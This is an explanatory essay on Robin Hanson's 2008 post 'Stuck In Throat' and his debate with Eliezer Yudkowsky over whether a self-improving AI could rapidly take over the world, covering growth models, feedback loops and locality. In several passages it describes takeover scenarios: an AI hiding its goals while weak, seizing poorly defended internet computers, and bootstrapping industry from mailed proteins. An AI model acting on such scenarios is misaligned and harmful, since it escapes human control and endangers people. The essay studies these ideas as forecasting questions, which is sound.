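# Robin Hanson's "Stuck In Throat": the parts of the AI foom scenario he could not accept

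## What did Hanson's post say, and what led to it?

*Stuck In Throat* is a short blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, dated 30 November 2008 and written during a public debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it takes over the world. Yudkowsky took the possibility seriously enough to think people should work out in advance what goals such an AI should have. Hanson thought such a takeover very unlikely. In the post, he restates Yudkowsky's position in four paragraphs, accepts the last, and says what he finds hard to believe in the other three.

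Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the nonprofit later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, which was mainly about systematic mistakes in reasoning. They argued there in late 2008, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The institute later published the exchange as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also reprints the two men's comments on the posts.

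"Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI's very fast rise from below human ability to far above it. This is supposed to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which the AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with and each gain helps produce the next. Locality is the question of whether such growth stays inside one AI or one project, or spreads through the whole economy. By an AI's architecture, Hanson means its most important and least modular features, which nobody can add one at a time like facts in a database. A brain emulation (also "em" or "upload") is a working computer copy of a particular human brain.

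The term "Friendly AI" caused confusion early on. Yudkowsky uses it to mean an AI whose goals are known and deliberately chosen to be good for people. In mid-November Hanson wrote a post on "friendliness" that was actually about whether one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind can be far more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly, as long as it doesn't kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded a sentence.

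### Two earlier summaries

Hanson opened the November debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools using the tools themselves and keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built a working hypertext system and showed the first computer mouse in public in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, a small team of AI minds would be any more plausible.

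On 18 November, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed many points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, in two to six decades, and thought Yudkowsky expected programmers to get there first by writing an AI directly. He called that a modest disagreement. Their large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put it at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He added that it was up to Yudkowsky to show how his analysis led to that estimate.

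Yudkowsky did not respond to that request, so Hanson wrote the argument out for him in "AI Go Foom". (The ebook dates this post 10 November, which cannot be right, because it opens by quoting "Setting the Stage". It went up on the 18th at the earliest, and probably a little later.) His version has three steps:

1. A machine can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. Other things equal, machines are better placed to improve themselves.
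2. A mind that concentrates on improving itself grows slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. Its growth rate also depends on how many of its parts it can usefully change, so a machine should grow faster than a human brain.
3. Whatever grows faster eventually wins. If the advantage is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to a level where it could take over the world.

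The argument depends almost entirely on the "if" in the third step. The first two steps give a reason to expect some advantage in growth rate, but not one large enough to finish in days rather than decades. Hanson asked whether the summary was close enough to be worth answering.

Yudkowsky answered neither yes nor no. He apologised twice for being rushed and offered a different form of argument, based on the history of optimisation on Earth. By optimisation he means the production of improbably good designs, first by natural selection and then by people. He proposed fitting any reasonable curves to that history, then applying the same curves to an AI that puts much of its output of ideas back into becoming a better producer of ideas. He wrote that the resulting curve is flat below a certain threshold and "FOOM" above it.

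His illustration was a labourer with a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that dx/dt = kx, the distance grows exponentially, x = x₀eᵏᵗ. Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself.

But an exponential curve alone has no threshold, and its doubling time never changes. Two other cases he mentioned help explain the flat branch. One is Eurisko, a self-modifying program written by Douglas Lenat, which eventually stopped making progress. The other is the optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler run on its own source code gets faster once or twice and then stops, because running faster does not give it new ways to optimise. As a toy model, suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, r further improvements of the same size. One initial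 improvement then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … improvements. If r is 0.5, the sum settles at 2 and progress ends. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky's comment contains no such equation, and it does not estimate where the threshold lies or how steep the curve is above it.

Hanson had described a race between two growth rates, while Yudkowsky had described a feedback loop that either dies out or runs away. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's story seemed to depend on which innovations count as "meta" (improving the process of improvement itself) and which as ordinary. He pointed out that growth economists already pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates and which do not, and he wanted to see how Yudkowsky's distinction compared with theirs.

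Hanson had made an even earlier attempt in June 2008, after Yudkowsky published a long essay on optimisation. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson summed up the essay as the view that innovations at three distinct levels, in decreasing order of importance, largely determine how fast capability grows. *Stuck In Throat*, which opens with "Let me try again", was therefore at least his third attempt.

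### The position as Hanson restated it

According to the first paragraph of the new summary, people will probably get a human-level AI some time in the next few decades by having a stupid AI make itself smarter. The process would start slowly and quietly, and the world might not notice. Then it would speed up, and the AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, after which it could take over without warning.

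In the scenario as Hanson next describes it, an AI can outrun the society around it because it can change its basic mental architecture and people cannot change theirs. How long this takes depends crucially on the architecture it starts with, and current ones are so bad that an AI built on them "would take an eternity to foom." Better ones will come from hard, mathematical thinking that yields deep insights. This part changed the most since "AI Go Foom", and it looks like Hanson's attempt to incorporate Yudkowsky's reply. The "eternity" takes the place of the flat branch, but Hanson still writes about how long the process takes, whereas Yudkowsky had written about a threshold.

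The third paragraph is about control and has no counterpart in "AI Go Foom". In the scenario, nobody can contain an AI much smarter than people. If it wants to take over the world, it will, and it will then achieve whatever ends it has. Its makers learn little about those ends by watching it while it is weak, because the same behaviour in a weak system can fit many different aims. They have no idea what it wants unless they have carefully proved that it wants what they think it does.

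According to the last paragraph, the only reasonable strategy "in such a situation" is to try to be first with a friendly AI, if one cannot stop everyone else from trying. Hanson says he does not disagree with this paragraph, but that is a smaller concession than it can sound, because the advice is about the situation that the first three paragraphs describe.

Hanson made the condition explicit in a comment under Yudkowsky's preceding post, "Singletons Rule OK". Yudkowsky had asked him for a "line of retreat", meaning what he would favour if a fast takeoff turned out to be real. Hanson answered that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, "given these assumptions", and referred to *Stuck In Throat* as a place where he had tried to be clear about that. He added that a plan to build an AI that takes over sounds to the rest of the world like a declaration of total war. If new AIs cannot take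 over easily, projects that announce such a plan could provoke serious and harmful conflict for nothing.

### What Hanson could not swallow

Hanson finds the speed hardest to believe. He says the growth rate is far out of proportion to earlier growth rates, to what earlier trends would suggest, and to what most other AI researchers he had talked to think. His example of such a rate, "doubling in an hour", is his own illustration and shouldn't be quoted as Yudkowsky's forecast. Even Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky does not require it. An ability that doubled every hour for a week would grow by a factor of 2¹⁶⁸, roughly a 4 followed by 50 zeros, while a thousandfold gain in a week needs a doubling only about every 17 hours. Hanson's objection still applies at the slower rate, because that too is far faster than anything in economic history.

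Hanson also says speed matters because the supposed timescale is far shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". A lead time is how far the leading team is ahead of the next one, and a reaction time is how long everyone else needs to notice and respond. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If foom takes a week, the project finishes before any rival starts. If foom takes ten years, a six-month lead matters little, and rivals and governments have time to act. Speed is therefore what would let a powerful machine take over alone, so Hanson is already raising the question of locality, which he later came to stress. He calls speed the key point on which he awaits Yudkowsky's more detailed arguments.

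His second doubt is about architecture. He accepts that architectures can influence growth rates. If people were about to find one good enough to produce a foom, he would have to expect a foom. He doesn't expect one, so he "must also have trouble believing" that people will find such an architecture any time soon. This adds nothing to the case against speed, because he infers this doubt from the first.

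The next day Hanson gave an independent reason in a post about Cyc, Lenat's project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable and noted that it would make architecture-driven fooms less plausible. Yudkowsky replied that almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge.

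Three more doubts follow as one-line questions, without argument.

Does a single "smarts" parameter summarise most of what diverse AIs can do? The summary uses words like "stupider" and "smarter", as if ability were one number that rises past the human level. If ability is a bundle of separate skills, an AI might be far better than people at programming and much worse at getting people to do what it wants, and there would be no particular week in which it overtook them.

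In response to the claim about hidden goals, Hanson asks whether the creators could see what the AI wants by slowing its growth as it approaches human level. Yudkowsky's warning, as Hanson restates it, concerns behaviour at a level much below human, while Hanson is asking about the period just before the AI reaches human level. The creators would have to notice in time that this period had begun, which is difficult if the AI's whole rise takes a few days and starts quietly. The question is therefore much weaker for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate of the speed.

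Faster brain emulations might find it easier to track and manage a foom. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a living brain would experience a one-week foom as about nineteen years, which is plenty of time to react. This helps only if emulations exist before the self-improving AI does. Hanson expected emulations to come first, but by his account Yudkowsky expected the AI to.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook includes no comments by either man under *Stuck In Throat*. Yudkowsky's next post, on 1 December, discussed how badly Ray Kurzweil's predictions for the years up to 2009 were turning out. He later made the detailed case that Hanson was waiting for in two posts, which LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists as "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff".

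## Why did Hanson find the speed hardest to believe, and how did Yudkowsky answer?

Hanson gave his three grounds for doubting the speed (past growth rates, earlier trends and the opinions of AI researchers) in a single sentence, and explained them in his other writing. Despite these doubts, he thought the world economy might start doubling every month some time in the next century.

### Growth modes

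Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He gave his numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008). The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth was therefore some 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. Each switch took much less time than one doubling under the old mode.

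Hanson also gives a reason why growth is steady between switches. An economy has so many parts that even a huge gain in one does little for the whole. People use up the easy ideas first, which slows growth, but a larger economy can try more ideas, which speeds it up.

If the next switch resembled the last two, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his figure is somewhat faster than his rule implies.) If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he told Yudkowsky to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster.

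He thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause, because human time and attention are the economy's scarcest resources. Machines that did most mental work about as well as people would be enough, even if they did not keep getting smarter.

Hanson had already accepted a very fast future, but a foom would be far faster. Cutting the doubling time from 15 years to an hour multiplies the growth rate by about 130,000. Two successive jumps as large as the one to farming would multiply it by only 62,500.

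This record contains only two reasonably well-documented jumps, and Hanson's own readings of it have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected the next doubling time to fall between one month and four years. In the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he wrote "days, not years", and said that the data suggest this only weakly. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a statistical model of long-run growth doubted that fancy mathematics adds much to verbal debate when the data are so bad. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, also found it unclear how much weight such trends deserve in forecasting.

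When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series simply stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. With that much doubt about the series, he could not use it alone to justify his figure of less than 1% for a sudden takeover by one AI. He needed other reasons to think that a foom was a very small share of the ways in which the series could break.

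Hanson's appeal to AI researchers is the weakest of the three grounds. He gave no count and no names. In "Setting the Stage" he had said that most old AI researchers thought success was many decades off, but that opinion is about when human-level AI will arrive, not how fast things would go afterwards. Yudkowsky replied there that the statistician I. J. Good had proposed the "intelligence explosion" and that numerous AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson answered that the earlier descriptions were hand-wavy by the standards of growth economics, and asked for the best available analysis so that he could criticise it.

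### Lead times and reaction times

The table below illustrates Hanson's complaint that foom is faster than teams' lead times and reaction times. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. The last column shows how far ahead a project is of a rival that follows the same curve one day later.

| Doubling time | Time for a millionfold gain | Advantage from a one-day lead |
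| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 300 years | about 0.01% |
| 1 month | 20 months | about 2% |
| 1 hour | 20 hours | about 17 million times |

If doublings take a month, a government has more than a year to notice and act, and a rival a day behind is still a serious competitor. But if they take an hour, the process can finish before anyone has organized a response.

Yudkowsky agreed with this part. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", on 3 December, he wrote that people "can't count on warning, or time to react", and compared the situation to a nuclear reaction that doubles in a tenth of a second. But he rejected the idea that AI progress would look like today's exponential growth with a shorter doubling time.

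### The loop that history lacks

Yudkowsky gave his main answer in "Recursive Self-Improvement", which he posted on 1 December, the day after "Stuck In Throat". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He argued that past growth rates are a poor guide because the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacked.

His example is a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the money, the bond has paid out $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total y depends only on the time t, so y = f(t), and here f(t) = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the speed at which the total grows depends on the total so far. Yudkowsky writes this as

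dy/dt = f(y).

The same function f now takes the accumulated total as its input instead of the date, and it gives the total's growth rate instead of the total itself. For the bond, dy/dt = my, the same equation as for the wheelbarrow, so the total grows exponentially.

Four days later, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", Yudkowsky used a spendthrift friend to explain what doesn't count as such a loop. The friend earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Buying another $100 bond every year doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky's test is whether a $10,000 windfall would permanently raise the friend's earnings. It would if he habitually invests half of any money he finds. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow as $100,000 × e^(0.04t), with t in years, and double about every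 17 years.

For an AI, the counterpart of reinvestment is work on its own algorithms. Suppose programmers ask an AI to find a better way to store and retrieve memories, an ordinary programming task except that the AI's own memory uses the old method. If it finds a better one, it can install it and work on the next problem with a better memory. According to Yudkowsky, history had no such loop, because nothing that brains discovered was used to redesign them. Natural selection improved brains at a steady or mildly accelerating pace, and brains that stayed much the same then produced knowledge at an exponential pace or slightly faster.

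In the comments included in his ebook with Yudkowsky, Hanson replied that growth had opened new channels for growth before, and that whether the AI case is new depends on which features one emphasises. Yudkowsky called it a weak response to choose a description too coarse to show the feedback loop and then extend the old trend.

I think the loop is a real difference, and Yudkowsky's equation expresses it clearly. But no one can use the equation to predict how fast an AI will improve without specifying f, and Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise. He wrote in the same post that he did not think equations like this could really describe a self-improving AI.

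### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky treats Moore's Law as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months. He first asks whether it already contains a strong feedback loop, since chip engineers use computers. He guesses that giving Intel's engineers computers ten years older would lengthen the doubling time to 19 months and giving them computers ten years newer would shorten it to 17, which would make the loop weak.

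He then supposes that the engineers are themselves brain emulations running on the chips they design. They need 18 months of their own time for each doubling. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes 9 months on the calendar, then 4.5, and so on. The steps add up to

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If the engineers speed up continuously instead of waiting for each new generation of chips, the limit comes sooner. Let y be the engineers' own elapsed time in months. Then dy/dt = 2^(y/18), and y becomes infinite after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky's version, with simpler units, is dy/dt = eʸ, with the solution y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C.

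He acknowledges that physics would stop this before it reached infinity. He also calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offers it only to illustrate strong feedback. He finds it rather uninteresting because the engineers get faster without getting smarter.

The infinity depends on everything speeding up together. Yudkowsky assumes that the market, the investors and the robots doing the physical work all keep pace with the chips. Suppose that a tenth of each 18-month cycle is factory work that can't be hurried. No doubling can then take less than 1.8 months. As the engineers' thinking time shrinks towards nothing, the process settles into ordinary exponential growth, and a millionfold gain takes almost six years. That is very fast, but it looks much more like Hanson's forecast than like a foom. Yudkowsky did see that physical work might be the limit, and wrote that in that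 case one should put the progress of sensors and manipulators into the equation. This again assumes that they speed up with use.

Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models. He also thought that Yudkowsky used "recursive" to mean both accelerating growth and a loop of factors that help each other. Under the first meaning, one still has to show that a given AI is recursive, and under the second, that the loop accelerates. Yudkowsky answered that the word describes a difference between two versions of a system, and that the way to find out whether a system is recursive is to intervene, as with the $10,000 or the Intel engineers' computers. Hanson asked how to distinguish a "tremendous" effect from a merely fractional one, and the ebook includes no answer from Yudkowsky.

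Yudkowsky did better in a related exchange under "Underconstrained Abstractions". Hanson had pointed to his own growth model with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky read it and found that Moore's Law was an outside input and that the model left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson defended the usual practice of combining the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that chips a hundred times as fast could run a hundred times as many researchers, the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or any mixture, so the gain must be at least as large as if time itself ran a hundred times as fast. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

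### Sudden gains and the narrow keyhole

In "Hard Takeoff", on 2 December, Yudkowsky added routes to fast growth that don't depend on an AI rewriting itself. The simplest is a sudden gain in computing power. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many legally. Even if ten thousand times the computing power only makes it improve itself ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also runs on all the new hardware, so each helps more than before. Improvements that had been dying out might now each lead to more than one further improvement.

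Yudkowsky compared an AI's growth with human evolution. Human brain size grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. This is a good argument that an AI's growth could include abrupt jumps, but a weaker argument for sustained growth, because an AI can seize spare computers only once.

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that a gentle takeoff is improbable. He argued that any outcome between dying out and exploding needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

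The family of curves given by dy/dt = c·yᵖ shows how far this is true. The exponent p measures how strongly past progress helps further progress.

- If p is greater than 1, y becomes infinite in a finite time.
- If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If p lies between 0 and 1, y keeps growing without limit, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. With p = ½, it eventually grows as the square of time, so a hundredfold gain takes about ten times as long as the starting unit did.

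Plain exponential growth does require one exact value of p, as Yudkowsky said, but every value below it gives growth that is neither flat nor explosive. (He remarked in a comment that with sublinear returns the version with the loop is slower than the original. That is true only early on, since t²/4 overtakes √t after about two and a half units of time.) The constant c also matters because it sets the timescale. The same p can produce an explosion in a week or in a thousand years, depending on c. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore best read as one about timescales: only a few of the possible speeds of AI progress would look moderate to people. That is plausible if one knows nothing about c, but Hanson thought we could learn something about c from economic history.

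Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence against strong diminishing returns. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a thousand times, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Hanson answered that a factor of four is far from enough to show that natural selection doesn't meet diminishing returns, and asked whether anyone had published such a result. Yudkowsky didn't know of one. The comparison counts against the idea that each step in intelligence needs exponentially more brain, but it is little help in judging how hard it is to improve software.

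### Hockey sticks

Hanson's main reply, "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", appeared on 4 December. A hockey-stick plan is a business plan whose sales forecast stays flat and then shoots up. Hanson imagines a company that has studied many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand either grows much more slowly than the interest rate, and investors lose most of the million dollars they put in, or grows much faster, and they soon make billions. Even a 0.1% chance of the faster growth makes the investment look excellent.

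Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. The fast class may make up half of the possible models and still almost never occur in practice. Species and nations also have complicated dynamics, and few of them ever grow a thousandfold. He added that feedback loops are common in economics. For instance, more people produce more inventions, and cheaper transport allows more specialisation, including among the makers of transport.

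Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would never take off, and said that a good AI design seemed even harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that Microsoft's existence shows no universal law rules out hockey-stick growth. He also argued that much of the drag on human economies comes from bad incentives, unwieldy organisations and regulation, which a single mind would not have. He asked why returns should be expected to diminish fundamentally, and Hanson answered that people take the easy gains first.

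Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this two days before. He had asked why easy gains, if they run out, should run out at or below the human level rather than far above it. This is a strong point against anyone who thinks AI will stall near human ability, but a weaker one against Hanson, whose argument required only that the gains get harder fast enough to keep growth from exploding.

Hanson's general objection, in "Wrapping Up", was that dozens of factors usually develop together, several of them in feedback loops, and yet the combined result is "usually" exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He said anyone can get growth to infinity on paper by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out the rest, including diminishing returns. A real foom, he argued, needs a loop much stronger than everything that damps it.

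This is also the best answer to the keyhole argument. The industrial economy is full of feedback, and it has grown more or less exponentially through about ten doublings. If that growth needs a lucky balance, the balance seems easy to come by. Yudkowsky would reply that the balance held while human brains stayed the same. The argument was still unresolved at the end of 2008. Hanson's base rate came from cases without the new feedback loop that Yudkowsky was predicting, and nobody had measured how strong that loop would be.

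### Returns on reinvested cognition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to get better hardware or algorithms. He noted that economists, including Hanson, had modelled economic speedups, but that hardly anyone had modelled smarter minds that make still smarter ones.

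Yudkowsky illustrated the question of speed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, which was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as on their size. For an AI, a software improvement can bring returns at once, while a new chip factory takes years.

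Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

1. k is below 1. Work w on self-improvement yields only about log(w), and reinvesting the result adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the yield goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and then barely moves.
2. k is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up to a doubling time between a month and a year.
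3. k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly. One AI improves its software, gets hold of more computers, and is soon far ahead of everyone.

Yudkowsky attributes the middle view roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. He proposes that each side write down its return curves and identify which ones are inconsistent with history. This is a better way to argue than fitting a single equation, and it allows for diminishing returns, which Hanson had accused him of leaving out. But Yudkowsky presents the size of k as an open problem, so the paper doesn't give the number Hanson had been asking for.

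The case he gives for the middle view also involves more than speed. It rests partly on the fact that world growth has long been roughly exponential. The rest is a claim about locality, that one AI would contribute only a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science compared with an economy of seven billion people.

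## Did naming the doubts locate the real disagreement?

Naming the doubts only partly located the real disagreement. In *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson called the speed of foom the hardest part to believe. The next day Yudkowsky wrote that most critics object to the "fast" part, but that Hanson had objected to the "local" part. On 7 December Hanson agreed, writing in "Wrapping Up" that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and that this came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly anyone can find new insights about it. This was a much better question than the one about speed, and Yudkowsky had been asking himself nearly the same thing, but neither man got far in answering it.

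### Architecture or knowledge

Hanson began to move away from speed in "I Heart Cyc", where he backed Lenat's view that architecture is overrated. He wrote that if knowledge matters nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge even if they dislike its design, because no other collection came close in size. He also quoted a 1993 article in which Lenat and R. V. Guha called Cyc a shared information resource for many programs. If AI progress mostly means adding to such a resource, projects that share will tend to beat a project that works alone.

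To show that Cyc's knowledge was fake, Yudkowsky proposed a test that replaces every English name in a program with a random symbol and checks what the program can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc would keep little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that a person would fail the same test, since nobody can hold a conversation when every word is a random symbol. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't learn, and that nobody knew which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones.

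I don't think this exchange could have settled much. Cyc might be a failure even if knowledge is the bottleneck, because Lenat might have collected the wrong knowledge or stored it badly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew the line between architecture and content in different places. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture. Hanson said that a baby also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and he counted such well-chosen expectations as content. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, but his example, knowing to look for causal structure in the world, is very close to what Hanson had called content. So they could have agreed completely about how a mind learns and still given opposite answers to "how powerful is architecture?" A more useful question is how many large improvements remain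 that nobody can add piece by piece, and whether one team could find them before the others.

### Why gains might stay inside one AI

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted on 3 December, Yudkowsky argued for locality and against a scenario he attributed to Hanson. In that scenario, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy grows quickly with no single AI in front.

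Hanson first doubted that human-level specialist machines could exist. A human ability such as biology research depends on many parts of the mind working together, so he thought a machine with that ability could also learn many other jobs. He compared such a specialist to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

His main argument was that AIs of different designs can't easily trade what they have learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so they in effect think in different languages. This happens even if both run the same source code, and different architectures make it worse. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 could get databases of examples but almost never bought ready-made learning to plug into a new system, because it was easier to let the system learn everything again. Code improvements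 are also hard to trade, since an AI can install a change in itself much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code.

Yudkowsky allowed that very sophisticated AIs might be able to adopt each other's algorithms. But an AI that understands another's algorithms well enough to do so can probably do AI research itself, and he expected a foom to be under way by then. Shared growth would therefore require many AIs to reach that level before any one of them took off.

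Hanson answered on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology starts in many forms and then converges on a few, because people learn what works and because compatibility with others is useful. He contrasted visionaries at AI conferences, whose designs are naturally incompatible, with commercial software developers, who try much harder to follow standards and share code. He thought that human-level AI would need a vast amount of content, and that loners starting from scratch rarely beat groups that can pool their improvements. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture alone.

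Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be right about different stages of the same technology. Yudkowsky's barriers to sharing apply if an AI takes off while designs are still diverse, but the sharing Hanson describes applies if designs converge first. Hanson gave good reasons to expect convergence at some point, but he didn't show that it would come before the first AI able to improve itself.

Hanson also argued from history that those who start a major transition have gained less of an advantage each time, according to Kaj Sotala's 2013 summary of the debate. At most a few thousand early humans became the ancestors of everyone alive. When farming spread through Europe, invading farmers contributed only about 20–50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm too. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4% now, and Hanson guessed that starting the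 Industrial Revolution had multiplied its relative number of descendants by less than 2.5, though it gained more in wealth. He attributed the trend partly to people getting better at copying one another. If Yudkowsky was right that AIs would be bad at copying one another, the trend is a poor guide to AI, so it can't settle the argument about sharing.

### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up" Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers who use common standards, share content and improve their systems mostly by adding more of it. The whole AI sector might then grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead. Architecture would have to matter much more for one project to win.

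Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness, just enough to let the project find the next one. Twenty doublings multiply the system's power by about a million. Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough" for a takeover, which would need many more such insights or much stronger ones. In AI research, he had seen endless variations on a few old architectural ideas. He asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights, and whether such a series had ever occurred in natural selection.

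Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson estimated how much an AI would have to grow to overpower the world, measuring its capability by something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so the AI must reach about ten orders of magnitude above one person, and it presumably starts far below one person. He put the total growth at over twenty orders of magnitude, which would take about 66 insights if each one doubled the AI's capability.

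Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point. From there it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule. Further growth would follow.

Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so the gain Hanson had dismissed as far too small was the most Yudkowsky thought an AI would need to reach nanotechnology. Seven insights would be enough for his low estimate, a factor of a hundred. The comparison is rough, because Yudkowsky didn't say what he was measuring and Hanson's scale began much lower. But it shows that much of their disagreement about the number of insights was really about how much capability an AI needs before it becomes unstoppable. In an earlier exchange, Hanson had doubted that a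 week-old AI could take over the world by ordering a few proteins in the mail, while Yudkowsky thought a smart enough AI could use them to start building its own industry. They never went back to the twenty insights with this difference in mind.

### How each man explained the dispute

On 6 December Yudkowsky published "Is That Your True Rejection?", about people who dismiss his ideas because he has no PhD. He suspected that if he got a PhD, they would find another reason to dismiss the ideas. He wrote that when careful people disagree for a long time, the true causes are probably hard to communicate or notice, such as professional habits or intuitions that someone can't put into words. Hanson commented that there need not be one true objection, because many factors can combine to produce an estimate. I think this reply is important because someone whose low estimate comes from ten modest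 considerations may not be able to name one that would change his mind by itself.

Two days later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that he had worn himself out asking how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. This is almost the question Hanson had reached the day before. Yudkowsky didn't report an answer, but he guessed that the main trouble was Hanson's habit of treating minds as closed boxes that behave like people and only get cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky wanted to open the boxes, enlarge the brains, speed them up and redesign them. He wrote that he could not believe in a future where none of this made a dramatic difference.

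Hanson objected that he had written about faster emulations, and that any usable model must leave out detail. He later added that economists have many models of products that improve, and that mind parts could be such products. In his view, the two had been debating exactly how easily anyone can improve those parts and how much the improvements help.

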